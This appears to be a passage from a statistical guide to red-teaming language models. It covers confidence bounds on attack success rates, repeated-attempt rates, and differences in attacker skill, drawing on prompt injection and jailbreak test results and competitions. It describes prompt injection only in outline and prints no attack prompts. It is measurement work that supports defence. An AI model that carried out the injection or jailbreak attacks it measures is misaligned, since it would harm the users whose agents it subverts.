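A run of failures is common in tests of well-defended systems, and usually the evaluator only wants an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the same result was 31% because that interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% above it. A write-up should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

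For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The equation then reduces to p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. With ten attempts, the rule gives 30% instead of the exact 26%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound even for small samples and gives 25.6% here.

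| Straight failures | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The upper bound on the attack success rate falls slowly as failed attempts accumulate. Lowering it from 5% to 1% takes 240 more failures with no successes, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in total. Few teams of skilled human attackers could make that many attempts, so claims of very low rates nearly always depend on automation or large crowds.

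The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a real case in which a cautious bound was misleading. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three bounds the test's false positive rate at 3/13,000. Using this bound as the estimate overstates the rate and so makes her result look less worrying. It puts the chance that she had the disorder at just under 2%, compared with about 5% using an average rate based on the data and experts' advice.

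The same thing can happen with attack success rates. A developer who, to be cautious, takes 26% as the success rate before the safeguard was added will exaggerate how much the safeguard helped.

Combining several bounds also compounds their caution, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose an attacker must get past two independent safeguards, and each has stopped all ten attempts against it. Multiplying the two 26% upper bounds gives about 7%. But if the chance of getting past both safeguards were really that high, the probability that all 20 attempts would fail would be at most 0.25%. A 95% bound only needs that probability to be at most 5%, so the 7% is far more cautious than necessary.

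### How much the prior matters

Bayesian methods let an evaluator combine a few trials with earlier evidence, but with little data the result depends heavily on the prior. The table compares the uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally plausible, with the Jeffreys prior and an informative prior, Beta(1, 19). The informative prior has a mean success rate of 5% and carries the same weight as 20 trials.

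| Prior | 0 of 5: 95% upper bound | 0 of 100: 95% upper bound | 1 of 5: posterior average | 20 of 100: posterior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 39.3% | 2.9% | 28.6% | 20.6% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 30.6% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 20.3% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 19) | 11.7% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% |

After five attempts with no successes, the bounds differ by up to 28 percentage points. After 100, they differ by one point, but the uniform bound is still about one and a half times the Jeffreys bound. Further failures would shrink both bounds without bringing that ratio to one.

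Winkler and colleagues take this as an argument for informative priors. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are supposed to be neutral, but they give different results when the data are weakest. Both also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

Their example is a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. They also varied the weight given to the old dye's record, from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

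Earlier results can also help evaluate language models. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, recorded how often six GPT models answered each of 50 questions correctly and used those records to place new models among the six. Placements stayed stable with as few as 20 questions. With ten or fewer, they became less certain, and one model's most likely position had a probability below 50%. The study ranked models by ability and did not measure attacks.

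The case against informative priors is stronger in red teaming than in medicine, because systems and attackers both change quickly. For example, Anthropic's automated attacker had a 56.6% success rate against Claude Opus 4.8. If an evaluator of Claude Fable 5 had used that rate as a prior worth 20 attempts and then seen one success in 20 attempts, the posterior mean would have been 31%, nearly six times the 5.4% that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.

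A developer testing its own product also has a motive to choose an optimistic prior. With five real attempts, the Beta(1, 19) prior supplies four fifths of the total weight, so the result would reflect the developer's beliefs more than the trials.

An informative prior is still reasonable for an internal decision if the team writes it down before the trials and can state the evidence for it. A published result should also include the raw counts and an interval that doesn't depend on that prior, so that readers who reject the prior can still use the data.

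### What the interval leaves out

None of these intervals allows for a judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of the real successes, then 299 recorded failures support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

An interval for one group of attackers also doesn't apply to a more skilled group. The public bounty on Fable 5's safeguards produced two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.2 to 7 successes per 100,000. That interval is extremely narrow, but even allowing for the differences between the two tests, nobody could have used it to predict that AISI's experts would need only hours.

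Attacks developed after the trials are the hardest to account for. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) applied the Clopper–Pearson method to attacks that extract secrets from a processor's behaviour, such as its timing. They state two assumptions that evaluators of language models usually leave unstated. The first is that the attacker follows a fixed strategy, which can include reacting to what happens but not switching to a new plan. The second is that the results apply only to known attacks. Both assumptions exclude an attacker who later invents a better method.

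## Repeated attempts when the system's answers vary

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually send the same input again, and a language model may answer it differently. An interval for the one-attempt rate is therefore of limited use when an attacker is willing to try a hundred times. The evaluator needs the K-attempt rate, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, which depends on both the average chance of success per attempt and how much that chance varies between goals.

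### Why the same input can fail and then succeed

A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant answer are almost equally likely, the user may get either one by chance.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At 0 the model always picks the most probable piece, and at 1 it samples from the unadjusted probabilities. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that some models' answers still varied at 0. One possible cause is that servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which piece the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

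Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how temperature affects repeated attempts in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They tried 100 harmful goals 100 times each against four openly downloadable models, repeating the same input for each goal. At temperature 1, attacks succeeded at least once for 95 to 98 of the goals, depending on the model. At temperature 0, they succeeded for 74 to 86. The drop was steeper with a safeguard that makes the model assess each request for harm as part of its own answer. On one model with that safeguard, attacks succeeded for 59 goals at temperature 1 but only 16 at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model's safety decision was sampled again on each attempt, along with the rest of its answer.

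A low temperature doesn't reliably make a single attempt less likely to succeed. Monteuuis and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

The system may also have changed between attempts, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic adjusted its safeguards soon after release. Evaluators should record the date, model version and settings of every attempt. Otherwise they may pool results from different systems without noticing.

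### From one attempt to K attempts

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

K-attempt rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is small, this rate at first grows almost in proportion to K and then levels off near 100%. If p is 1%, the rate is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 95% for 299. The last figure corresponds to the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes.

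A test covers many goals, each with its own p. The K-attempt rate for the whole test is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over the goals. Evaluators may be tempted to put the average p into the formula instead, but that usually gives a higher number. Three invented systems, all with a one-attempt rate of 5%, show how much higher:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
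|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every goal | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 9% for half the goals, 1% for the rest | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| 50% for a tenth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last system, a tenth of the goals break almost immediately and further attempts achieve nothing. The gap generally arises because only the first success at each goal counts, so many successes are repeats on easy goals that would have counted on other goals. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p rises, so its average across goals can't exceed its value at the average p (Jensen's inequality). The single-p formula is exact only if every goal is equally hard.

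A published average can therefore be consistent with a wide range of K-attempt rates. For its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic sent the model 49 malicious requests in its coding tool, ten times each and without extra safeguards. The model refused 77.8% of the time. The ten-attempt success rate could be anywhere from about 22%, if the same requests worked every time and the others never did, to 100%, if every request worked at least once.

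Zhang and colleagues kept records for each goal, and their data contain both patterns. On one model, a safeguard stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but the roughly 23 that succeeded were spread over 12 of the 100 goals, within 100 attempts per goal. Another safeguard stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the roughly 444 that succeeded were concentrated on 10 goals. The first safeguard let through almost twenty times fewer attempts, yet the two are too close to rank by the number of goals on which a persistent attacker succeeds.

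They also tested a defence that cut the success rate of single attempts from 50% to 33%, but the share of goals achieved within 100 attempts fell only from 95% to 93%.

A large K also gives weak successes more chances to count. On one model, attacks succeeded within 100 attempts for 67 of the 100 goals, but the model gave specific, usable details for only 24 of them. An evaluator who cares about real harm should apply that stricter criterion before computing the K-attempt rate.

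### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it published success rates from a test by Gray Swan at three numbers of attempts. The test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the chart. The table adds what the formula predicts for ten attempts if every goal has the same p:

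| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, predicted | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

For 100 attempts, the formula predicts an attack success rate above 99% for every model, but the observed rates were all lower than predicted, by 36 percentage points for Opus 4.5. Either the goals differ widely in difficulty, or attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so that an attacker who has failed ten times is likely to keep failing. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An evaluator could try unrelated attacks on the goals that no attempt achieved and see whether those fail too.

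All three Opus 4.5 rates are close to what a simple mixture of goals would produce. If 63% of goals broke with probability 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% never broke, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. This fit doesn't show that 37% of the goals are safe, because goals that break once in several thousand attempts would give almost the same results in this test.

The rates also depend on which attacks are used. Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models, so 4.7% is not the success rate of an average attack. Anthropic expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better than 63%.

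VentureBeat reported the three rates, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as results for coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to Gray Swan's benchmark, which matches the system card, where they come from a benchmark of agents using tools. The card's separate coding results are much lower and come from Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks as it goes. When Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before answering, Shade's success rate was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. Without the extended reasoning, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

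If p were the same for every goal, the predicted success rates for 200 attempts would be about 45% and 75%. An attacker that learns from its failures should do better than independent repetition, so the shortfall suggests that most of the coding goals were far harder than the average implies.

### Later results and the number of goals

Anthropic also ran Shade against agents that operate a computer through its screen. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning failed. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against its successor, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Additional safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57.1%. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed.

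The newer model isn't necessarily weaker on screens, since Anthropic had said after Opus 4.5's perfect result that it would develop stronger attacks for this test. By September 2026 Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 5.5, which it said did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the model's system card.

All the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of 1/14 (78.6% is 11/14 and 57.1% is 8/14), so the test probably had only 14 goals. Making hundreds of attempts per goal doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few goals. The Wilson interval for 11 of 14 runs from 52% to 92%. Even Opus 4.5's result of 0 of 14 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 19% on the share of similar goals that Shade could break in 200 attempts.

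Small differences between rates are even less informative. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 200-attempt attack success rate of 85.7% without additional safeguards and 92.9% with them. The difference is a single goal, which is weak evidence that the safeguards made attacks easier. With the safeguards, the one-attempt rate fell from 14.2% to 9.1%.

### Estimating the K-attempt rate from recorded attempts

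The obvious way to measure a ten-attempt rate is to make ten attempts at each goal and count the goals that broke. If the evaluator has recorded more than ten, a better estimate uses all of them. Suppose a goal has n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, and imagine picking K of the n at random. Write C(n, K) for the number of ways to choose K items from n. Of these groups, C(n − c, K) contain only failures. The share with at least one success is

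estimated K-attempt rate = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

If two of ten attempts succeed and K = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 77.8%. If fewer than K attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all goals, as Zhang and colleagues did with 100 attempts per goal.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because it averages over all groups of K attempts and each group is a fair trial of what a K-attempt attacker would experience. Putting the observed share c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^K is simpler but biased. If the true p is 10%, the real ten-attempt rate is 65%, but an evaluator who made ten attempts and used the simpler formula would get 49% on average. Chance variation in c/n pulls this estimate down, whereas averaging p over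 goals pushes the estimate up.

The estimator can't be used for K above n, because it requires picking K attempts from the n that were made. No other unbiased estimator exists for K above n either. The expected value of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^K has degree K, so the two can't agree at every p. For example, if all 100 attempts at a goal fail, p could be anywhere from 0 to 3%, so the success rate over 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0 to practically 100%.

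Estimates are also noisy when K is close to n. At K = n, each goal contributes either 0% or 100%, and a single lucky success is enough to make it 100%.

Picking attempts at random makes sense only if their order doesn't matter. Shade's 200th attempt benefits from the previous 199, so shuffling them would misrepresent how the attacker works. For attackers that learn, the evaluator should make the attempts in order and count the goals broken within the first K attempts.

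Each attempt must also draw a new random sample of the system's output. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs did not. They had sent an identical input 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Although each response looked normal on its own, the 100 responses differed only because of small irregularities in the server, so the data amounted to one attempt copied 100 times. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

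The current recommendation is to divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts and report the median across goals. A value near 1 indicates that the attempts were real repeat trials, since most of them drew different responses. A low value is a warning that needs explaining, but the cause may be harmless, because some safeguards send the same fixed refusal every time they block a request.

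### Extrapolating beyond the recorded attempts

Evaluators sometimes want the rate for 1,000 or 10,000 attempts without making them. One approach is to plot the share of unbroken goals against K, with both on logarithmic scales, and extend the line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, with constants A and b estimated from the data:

share unbroken ≈ A × K^(−b)

In the Opus 4.5 test, 66.4% of goals were unbroken after 10 attempts and 37.0% after 100, so a tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the unbroken share by 0.56. Under a power law, another tenfold increase would leave 21% unbroken, for a 1,000-attempt success rate of 79%. But the same power law puts the unbroken share after one attempt at 119%, which is impossible, so at best it holds only for larger K.

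After K attempts, the goals the attacker has not yet achieved are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability p below roughly 1/K. The share of goals remaining follows a power law in K if the number of goals with p below x is proportional to x^b as x approaches zero. Extrapolating the power law to more attempts therefore assumes that weak spots too rare to show up in the test follow the same pattern as those that did. If some goals are unbreakable, the success rate will level off below the projection. If many goals share a very small p, the rate will seem to level off and then rise again.

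Data from 100 attempts may not be enough to distinguish these cases. In the earlier mixture for Opus 4.5, 37% of goals are unbreakable, so the success rate never exceeds 63% however long the attacker continues. Suppose instead that 60% of goals break with probability 7.8% per attempt and the other 40% with probability 0.08%. This mixture also gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, but the rate rises to 82% for 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% for 10,000.

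Zhang and colleagues saw an extrapolation fail on real data. They adapted a method by Feng and colleagues in which p varies between goals according to a beta distribution, and added a group of unbreakable goals. For three models, the fitted curve projected 1,000-attempt rates of 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%. These projections were too low, because the team had already measured 67%, 22% and 15% with 100 attempts, and the rate can't fall as attempts are added. In their data, some goals broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, which a single beta distribution couldn't represent. They drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

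An evaluator with 100 attempts per goal would do well to repeat their check by fitting the curve to the first 20 or 30 and seeing whether it predicts the rest. A curve that fails this test is useless for predicting results at 1,000 attempts, and one that passes may still be wrong with more attempts. An attacker making 10,000 attempts might also lose the account or meet updated safeguards along the way, and no curve fitted to earlier attempts allows for that.

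### How much a rerun can change the result

Zhang and colleagues repeated one experiment on all four models with a new random seed:

| Model | Successful attempts, first run and rerun | Goals broken out of 100, first run and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.69%, 4.62% | 67, 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.16%, 2.84% | 22, 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.77%, 1.90% | 22, 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22%, 0.20% | 15, 8 |

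The share of successful attempts barely changed, but on Gemma the number of broken goals fell by almost half. That model had only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, and it's largely luck whether these fall on 15 goals or 8. If the two results are treated as independent counts, they are about one and a half standard errors apart, so chance alone could explain the difference. The Gemma rerun also used different hardware, as did two of the other reruns, and this may also have affected the result. Whatever the cause, the 100-attempt rate is least stable for well-defended systems, where evaluators most want to detect small improvements.

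The intervals that Zhang and colleagues put around their counts had a more serious problem. The researchers computed them with a two-stage bootstrap, which draws 100 goals at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and then generates new successes for each goal as if its observed success rate were its true one. To check the method, they simulated tests with 100 goals, 100 attempts per goal and a true p of 1%, which makes the true 100-attempt rate 63.4%. The 95% intervals contained that rate in only 4% of the simulated datasets.

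The second stage causes the failure. A goal with no successes has an observed rate of 0, so resampling can never count it as broken. A goal with one success in 100 is left unbroken in 37% of resamples. This stage can therefore only remove goals from the count of broken goals, and the bootstrapped rates in this simulation average about 47%. The lower limits never exceeded the true rate in the simulation, so the team treats only those limits as bounds.

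When K equals n, the intervals from the previous section work better than the two-stage bootstrap. Each goal either broke or didn't, so if the goals are a fair sample, the number that broke follows the binomial model. For 15 of 100 goals, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 9% to 24%, whereas the two-stage bootstrap gave 5% to 17%. When K is smaller than n, an evaluator can resample only the goals and keep each goal's attempts unchanged. This still fails when no goals broke, for the same reason as before.

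A judge can add randomness too. Monteuuis and colleagues collected repeated verdicts from language-model judges and counted a success only if all of them agreed. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came entirely from variation in the judge's verdicts. For one attack, the ten-verdict success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

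They conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Requiring unanimous verdicts can also miss real successes. A judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of the inconsistency at no extra cost, although the judge may still make the same mistake every time.

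Monteuuis and colleagues also repeated their attacks with five different seeds. Results varied by up to 20 percentage points in most configurations and by 50 in one. The test had only ten requests, so each was worth ten points, and these ranges reflect the small size of the test more than the attacks. The researchers recommend averaging over at least three seeds, which reduces the effect of chance in a single run but still leaves only ten requests in the test.

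## Attackers of unequal skill

Rerunning a test with a new random seed shows how much the system's answers vary with the same attackers. Changing the attackers can change the result far more. In the invented exercise, A succeeded on five of ten attempts, B on one, and the other six people on none. A's first five attempts predicted the next five fairly well, so the later attempts added little new information. They also revealed almost nothing about how a ninth person would do. The 80 attempts therefore can't be treated as 80 independent observations of the system's attackers.

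### Correlation within an attacker and the design effect

Let p be the average success rate and ρ (rho) the correlation between two attempts by the same attacker. If some attackers are better than others but each attacker's own attempts are otherwise independent, then

ρ = (variance of the attackers' true rates) / [p(1 − p)]

It is 0 if all attackers have the same chance of success, and 1 if every attacker either always succeeds or always fails.

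A single attempt has variance p(1 − p), so the number of successes in m independent attempts has variance m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. The total is then m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is larger than the independent value by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
effective sample size = number of attempts / design effect

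In the exercise, the eight attackers' rates average 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. Dividing that deviation by √8 gives a standard error of about 6.2 points, whereas the formula for 80 independent attempts gives 2.9. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives a design effect of 4.4, so the 80 attempts are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. With ten attempts per attacker, that implies a ρ of about 0.38.

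More attempts by the same people soon add little information. As the number of attempts per person, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of attackers divided by ρ, or 21 in this case. Even if each of the eight people made a thousand attempts, the evaluator would gain the equivalent of only three more independent attempts.

The same limit applies to real tests by small expert teams. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven specialists submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. The study doesn't report ρ, but if ρ were only 0.1, the 2,894 attacks would be about as informative as 70 independent ones for predicting how other specialists would do.

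When attackers make different numbers of attempts, m in the formula should be the sum of the squared attempt counts divided by the total number of attempts. If one person makes 100 attempts and nine people make 10 each, the ordinary average is 19 but the correct m is about 57, because most of the attempts come from one person.

### Intervals computed over attackers

The simplest remedy is to calculate one rate per attacker and treat the attackers as the data. With J attackers, the usual interval is

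average rate ± t × (standard deviation of the rates) / √J

where t replaces 1.96 to allow for estimating the standard deviation from few people. For eight attackers t is 2.36, and the interval runs from −7% to 22%. A negative success rate is impossible. The formula assumes that averages vary symmetrically, but here one person supplies most of the average and nobody can score below zero.

| Method | What it estimates | 95% interval |
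|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 80 independent attempts | Average rate | 3.5% to 15.4% |
| t interval over 8 attackers | Average rate | −7.2% to 22.2% |
| Bootstrap over 8 attackers | Average rate | 0% to 20% |
| Wilson, 18 effective attempts | Average rate | 1.6% to 28.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 2 of 8 attackers | Share who succeed within ten attempts | 3.2% to 65.1% |

The bootstrap in the table resamples whole attackers and keeps all of each attacker's attempts. Anglin calls this a cluster bootstrap and contrasts it with a hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples each attacker's attempts and is more conservative. Resampling only the attempts would miss the differences between attackers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns of the same mistake in tests of agents that operate computers, where resampling only individual runs ignores differences in difficulty between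 tasks.

With eight people, even the cluster bootstrap is unreliable. About a tenth of the resamples leave out both A and B and so give a success rate of zero, and no resample can include anyone better than A. Anglin proposes adding imaginary successes and failures to stabilise such intervals when samples are small and rates are extreme.

The Wilson interval with 18 effective attempts is a reasonable quick fix, since it stays above zero and allows for clustering. But it treats the design effect as known, and the estimate of 4.4 depends on A. Without A, the design effect is 1.0, the value expected if the remaining seven people were equally skilled.

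The last row of the table estimates a different rate, the share of people who get through within ten attempts, and requires no assumption about correlation within attackers. Each person either got through or didn't, so the binomial model applies if the eight are a fair sample of some larger pool.

### Modelling the spread of skill

If every attacker had a 7.5% chance per attempt, about 54% would succeed at least once in ten attempts. In the exercise only 25% did. The beta-binomial model accounts for this by giving each attacker j a personal rate p_j drawn from a beta distribution:

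p_j ~ Beta(a, b)
successes of attacker j ~ Binomial(m_j, p_j)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). Matching these to 7.5% and 0.38 gives a ≈ 0.12 and b ≈ 1.51. Under this model, a new attacker has about a 25% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, consistent with the observed results. The eight results are about 200 times more probable under it than if everyone had the same 7.5% rate, which is strong evidence of unequal skill even from so few people.

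The model also revises the estimates for individuals. Attacker j's estimated rate becomes

(a + successes) / (a + b + attempts)

A's estimated rate drops from 50% to 44%, and the estimates for the six people who never succeeded rise from 0% to about 1%. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Extreme results are partly luck, so moving the estimates towards the group average makes them more accurate on average. Estimates based on fewer attempts move further.

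A hierarchical Bayesian model does the same thing but also allows for uncertainty about the group itself. A common version describes skill on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) means the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

successes of attacker j ~ Binomial(m_j, p_j)
logit(p_j) = μ + σ × z_j, with z_j ~ Normal(0, 1)

μ is the typical attacker's log-odds of success, and σ is how much skill varies among attackers. The evaluator sets a prior for each, and the software returns a range of plausible values for μ, σ and every p_j together.

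### HiBayES, and what it could learn from eight people

The best-documented tool of this kind in AI evaluation is HiBayES, an open-source package from AISI for tests with nested results, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's examples shows why nesting matters even with plenty of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two subjects. Pooling attempts across attackers similarly gives the most weight to whoever makes the most attempts.

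In an example closer to red teaming, four models attempted 165 tool-use tasks, generally ten times per task at each setting. Models usually solved a task either every time or never, much as most attackers in the exercise never succeeded. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model.

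*HiBayES* recommends its method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But its low-data example had 11,650 observations, and the model could use 165 tasks to estimate how much tasks vary. Eight attackers provide only eight observations of skill, however many attempts each makes. According to UK AISI's summary of *HiBayES*, all the results come from public benchmarks, so the published examples don't test the method on human attackers.

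With so few people, the prior on σ has a large influence. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that put 95% of its probability on values of σ below 0.2. For attackers with a typical rate of 7.5%, a σ of 0.2 would mean that nearly everyone's rate was between 5% and 11%. Combined with their prior for the average, centred on 50%, this prior on σ would pull A's estimated rate from 50% down to little more than 10%. Those priors did no harm with thousands of questions per subject, but they would be badly wrong for attackers. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the priors before the analysis, which would show an evaluator that the simulated attackers were far too alike.

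A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that HiBayES estimates of how much extra reasoning helps a model changed four times less with the amount of data than cluster bootstrap estimates did. That stability is useful, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are right. NIST's report AI 800-3, which studied a closely related family of models, concludes that well-specified models estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but rely on more assumptions, some of which the data can help to check.

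A hierarchical model fitted to the results of the eight people in the exercise could show that skill varies and that the average rate is probably below 30%, and could give sensible estimates for each person. The spread in skill would remain very uncertain, so the evaluator should run the model with a narrow and a wide prior on σ and report both results.

### The average attacker, a new attacker and the best of N

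If we only want to estimate how well these eight people did on average, their skill is fixed and the only uncertainty comes from luck. The standard error is then about 2.3 points, even smaller than the 2.9 points for 80 independent attempts. This standard error may suit a developer who always uses the same staff to check for changes in a system, but it doesn't apply to other attackers.

Predicting how a new attacker will do requires treating the eight attackers as a sample from a larger pool. The standard error of the pool's average success rate is 6.2 points. If a new attacker comes from the same pool, the chance that they get through in ten attempts is about 25%, with an interval from 3% to 65%.

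Developers of widely used systems often worry more about the best of many attackers. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets through within the allowed number of attempts. The chance that at least one of N independent attackers does so has the same form as the K-attempt rate:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 25%, ten attackers have a 94% chance of at least one success. If q is 3.2%, the bottom of the interval, ten attackers have a 28% chance, but 100 have a 96% chance. So although the exercise measures q poorly, it gives good reason to expect that at least one of 100 similar attackers would break the system.

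The exercise is much less informative about how good the best attacker would be. If F(s) is the share of the pool whose success rate is at most s, the chance that all N attackers are at or below s is F(s)^N. The best attacker's median success rate is the value of s at which this chance equals one half. For large N, about 0.7/N of the pool exceeds that rate. To estimate it for the best of 100 people, the evaluator needs to know the success rates of roughly the top 0.7% of the pool.

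Suppose an eighth of one pool resembles A, an eighth resembles B, and nobody else ever succeeds. The best of 100 people from this pool will almost certainly have a success rate of 50%. A second pool is the same except that one person in a hundred is an expert with a success rate of 95%. Eight people drawn from the second pool will include no expert 92% of the time, and their results will then look just like those from the first pool. But 100 people will include at least one expert 63% of the time, and 300 will 95% of the time.

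Fitting a curve doesn't solve this problem. The beta distribution above predicts that the best of 100 attackers will succeed about 80% of the time, but that figure comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, since no attacker in the data succeeded more than 50% of the time. If the threat model includes experts, testing experts directly is far more informative than extrapolating from amateurs.

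A group of attackers can also have a higher success rate than its best member. *Render Before Reading* pooled the attacks that people and automated methods had found in one setting and replayed them against all the models. The paper notes that the pooled success rate need not equal the best single attacker's, because different attacks may work on different goals. Attackers who share their methods should therefore count as a team.

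### Thousands of attackers in the Gray Swan competitions

Large contests are the best public source of data on how much attackers differ in skill. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a month-long competition in which people attacked AI agents built on 22 language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes. That is a pooled success rate of about 3.5%, with an average of around 900 attempts and 31 successes per participant.

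The leaders did far better. Gray Swan (2025) credits the top ten with between 835 and 924 "unique breaks" each, 8,955 in total. If each unique break is one of the 62,000 successes, these ten, half a percent of the participants, produced at least 14% of the successes. A random sample of eight participants would have included none of the ten 96% of the time.

Those counts probably understate the leaders' lead. Five people tied on 924, and Gray Swan broke the tie by speed. There were 44 goals and 22 models, and 924 is 44 × 21, so the five had probably completed every combination that counted towards the ranking. With that ceiling, the counts can't show which of them was best or by how much.

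It also can't separate skill from persistence, since Gray Swan did not publish the number of attempts behind each total. At the pooled success rate, 924 successes would take nearly 27,000 attempts. The leaders may have succeeded much more often than average, tried much more often, or both. Practice also affects success rates. OpenAI's o3 joined the contest late, after participants had had time to learn what worked on other models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the late entry may have inflated o3's measured success rate.

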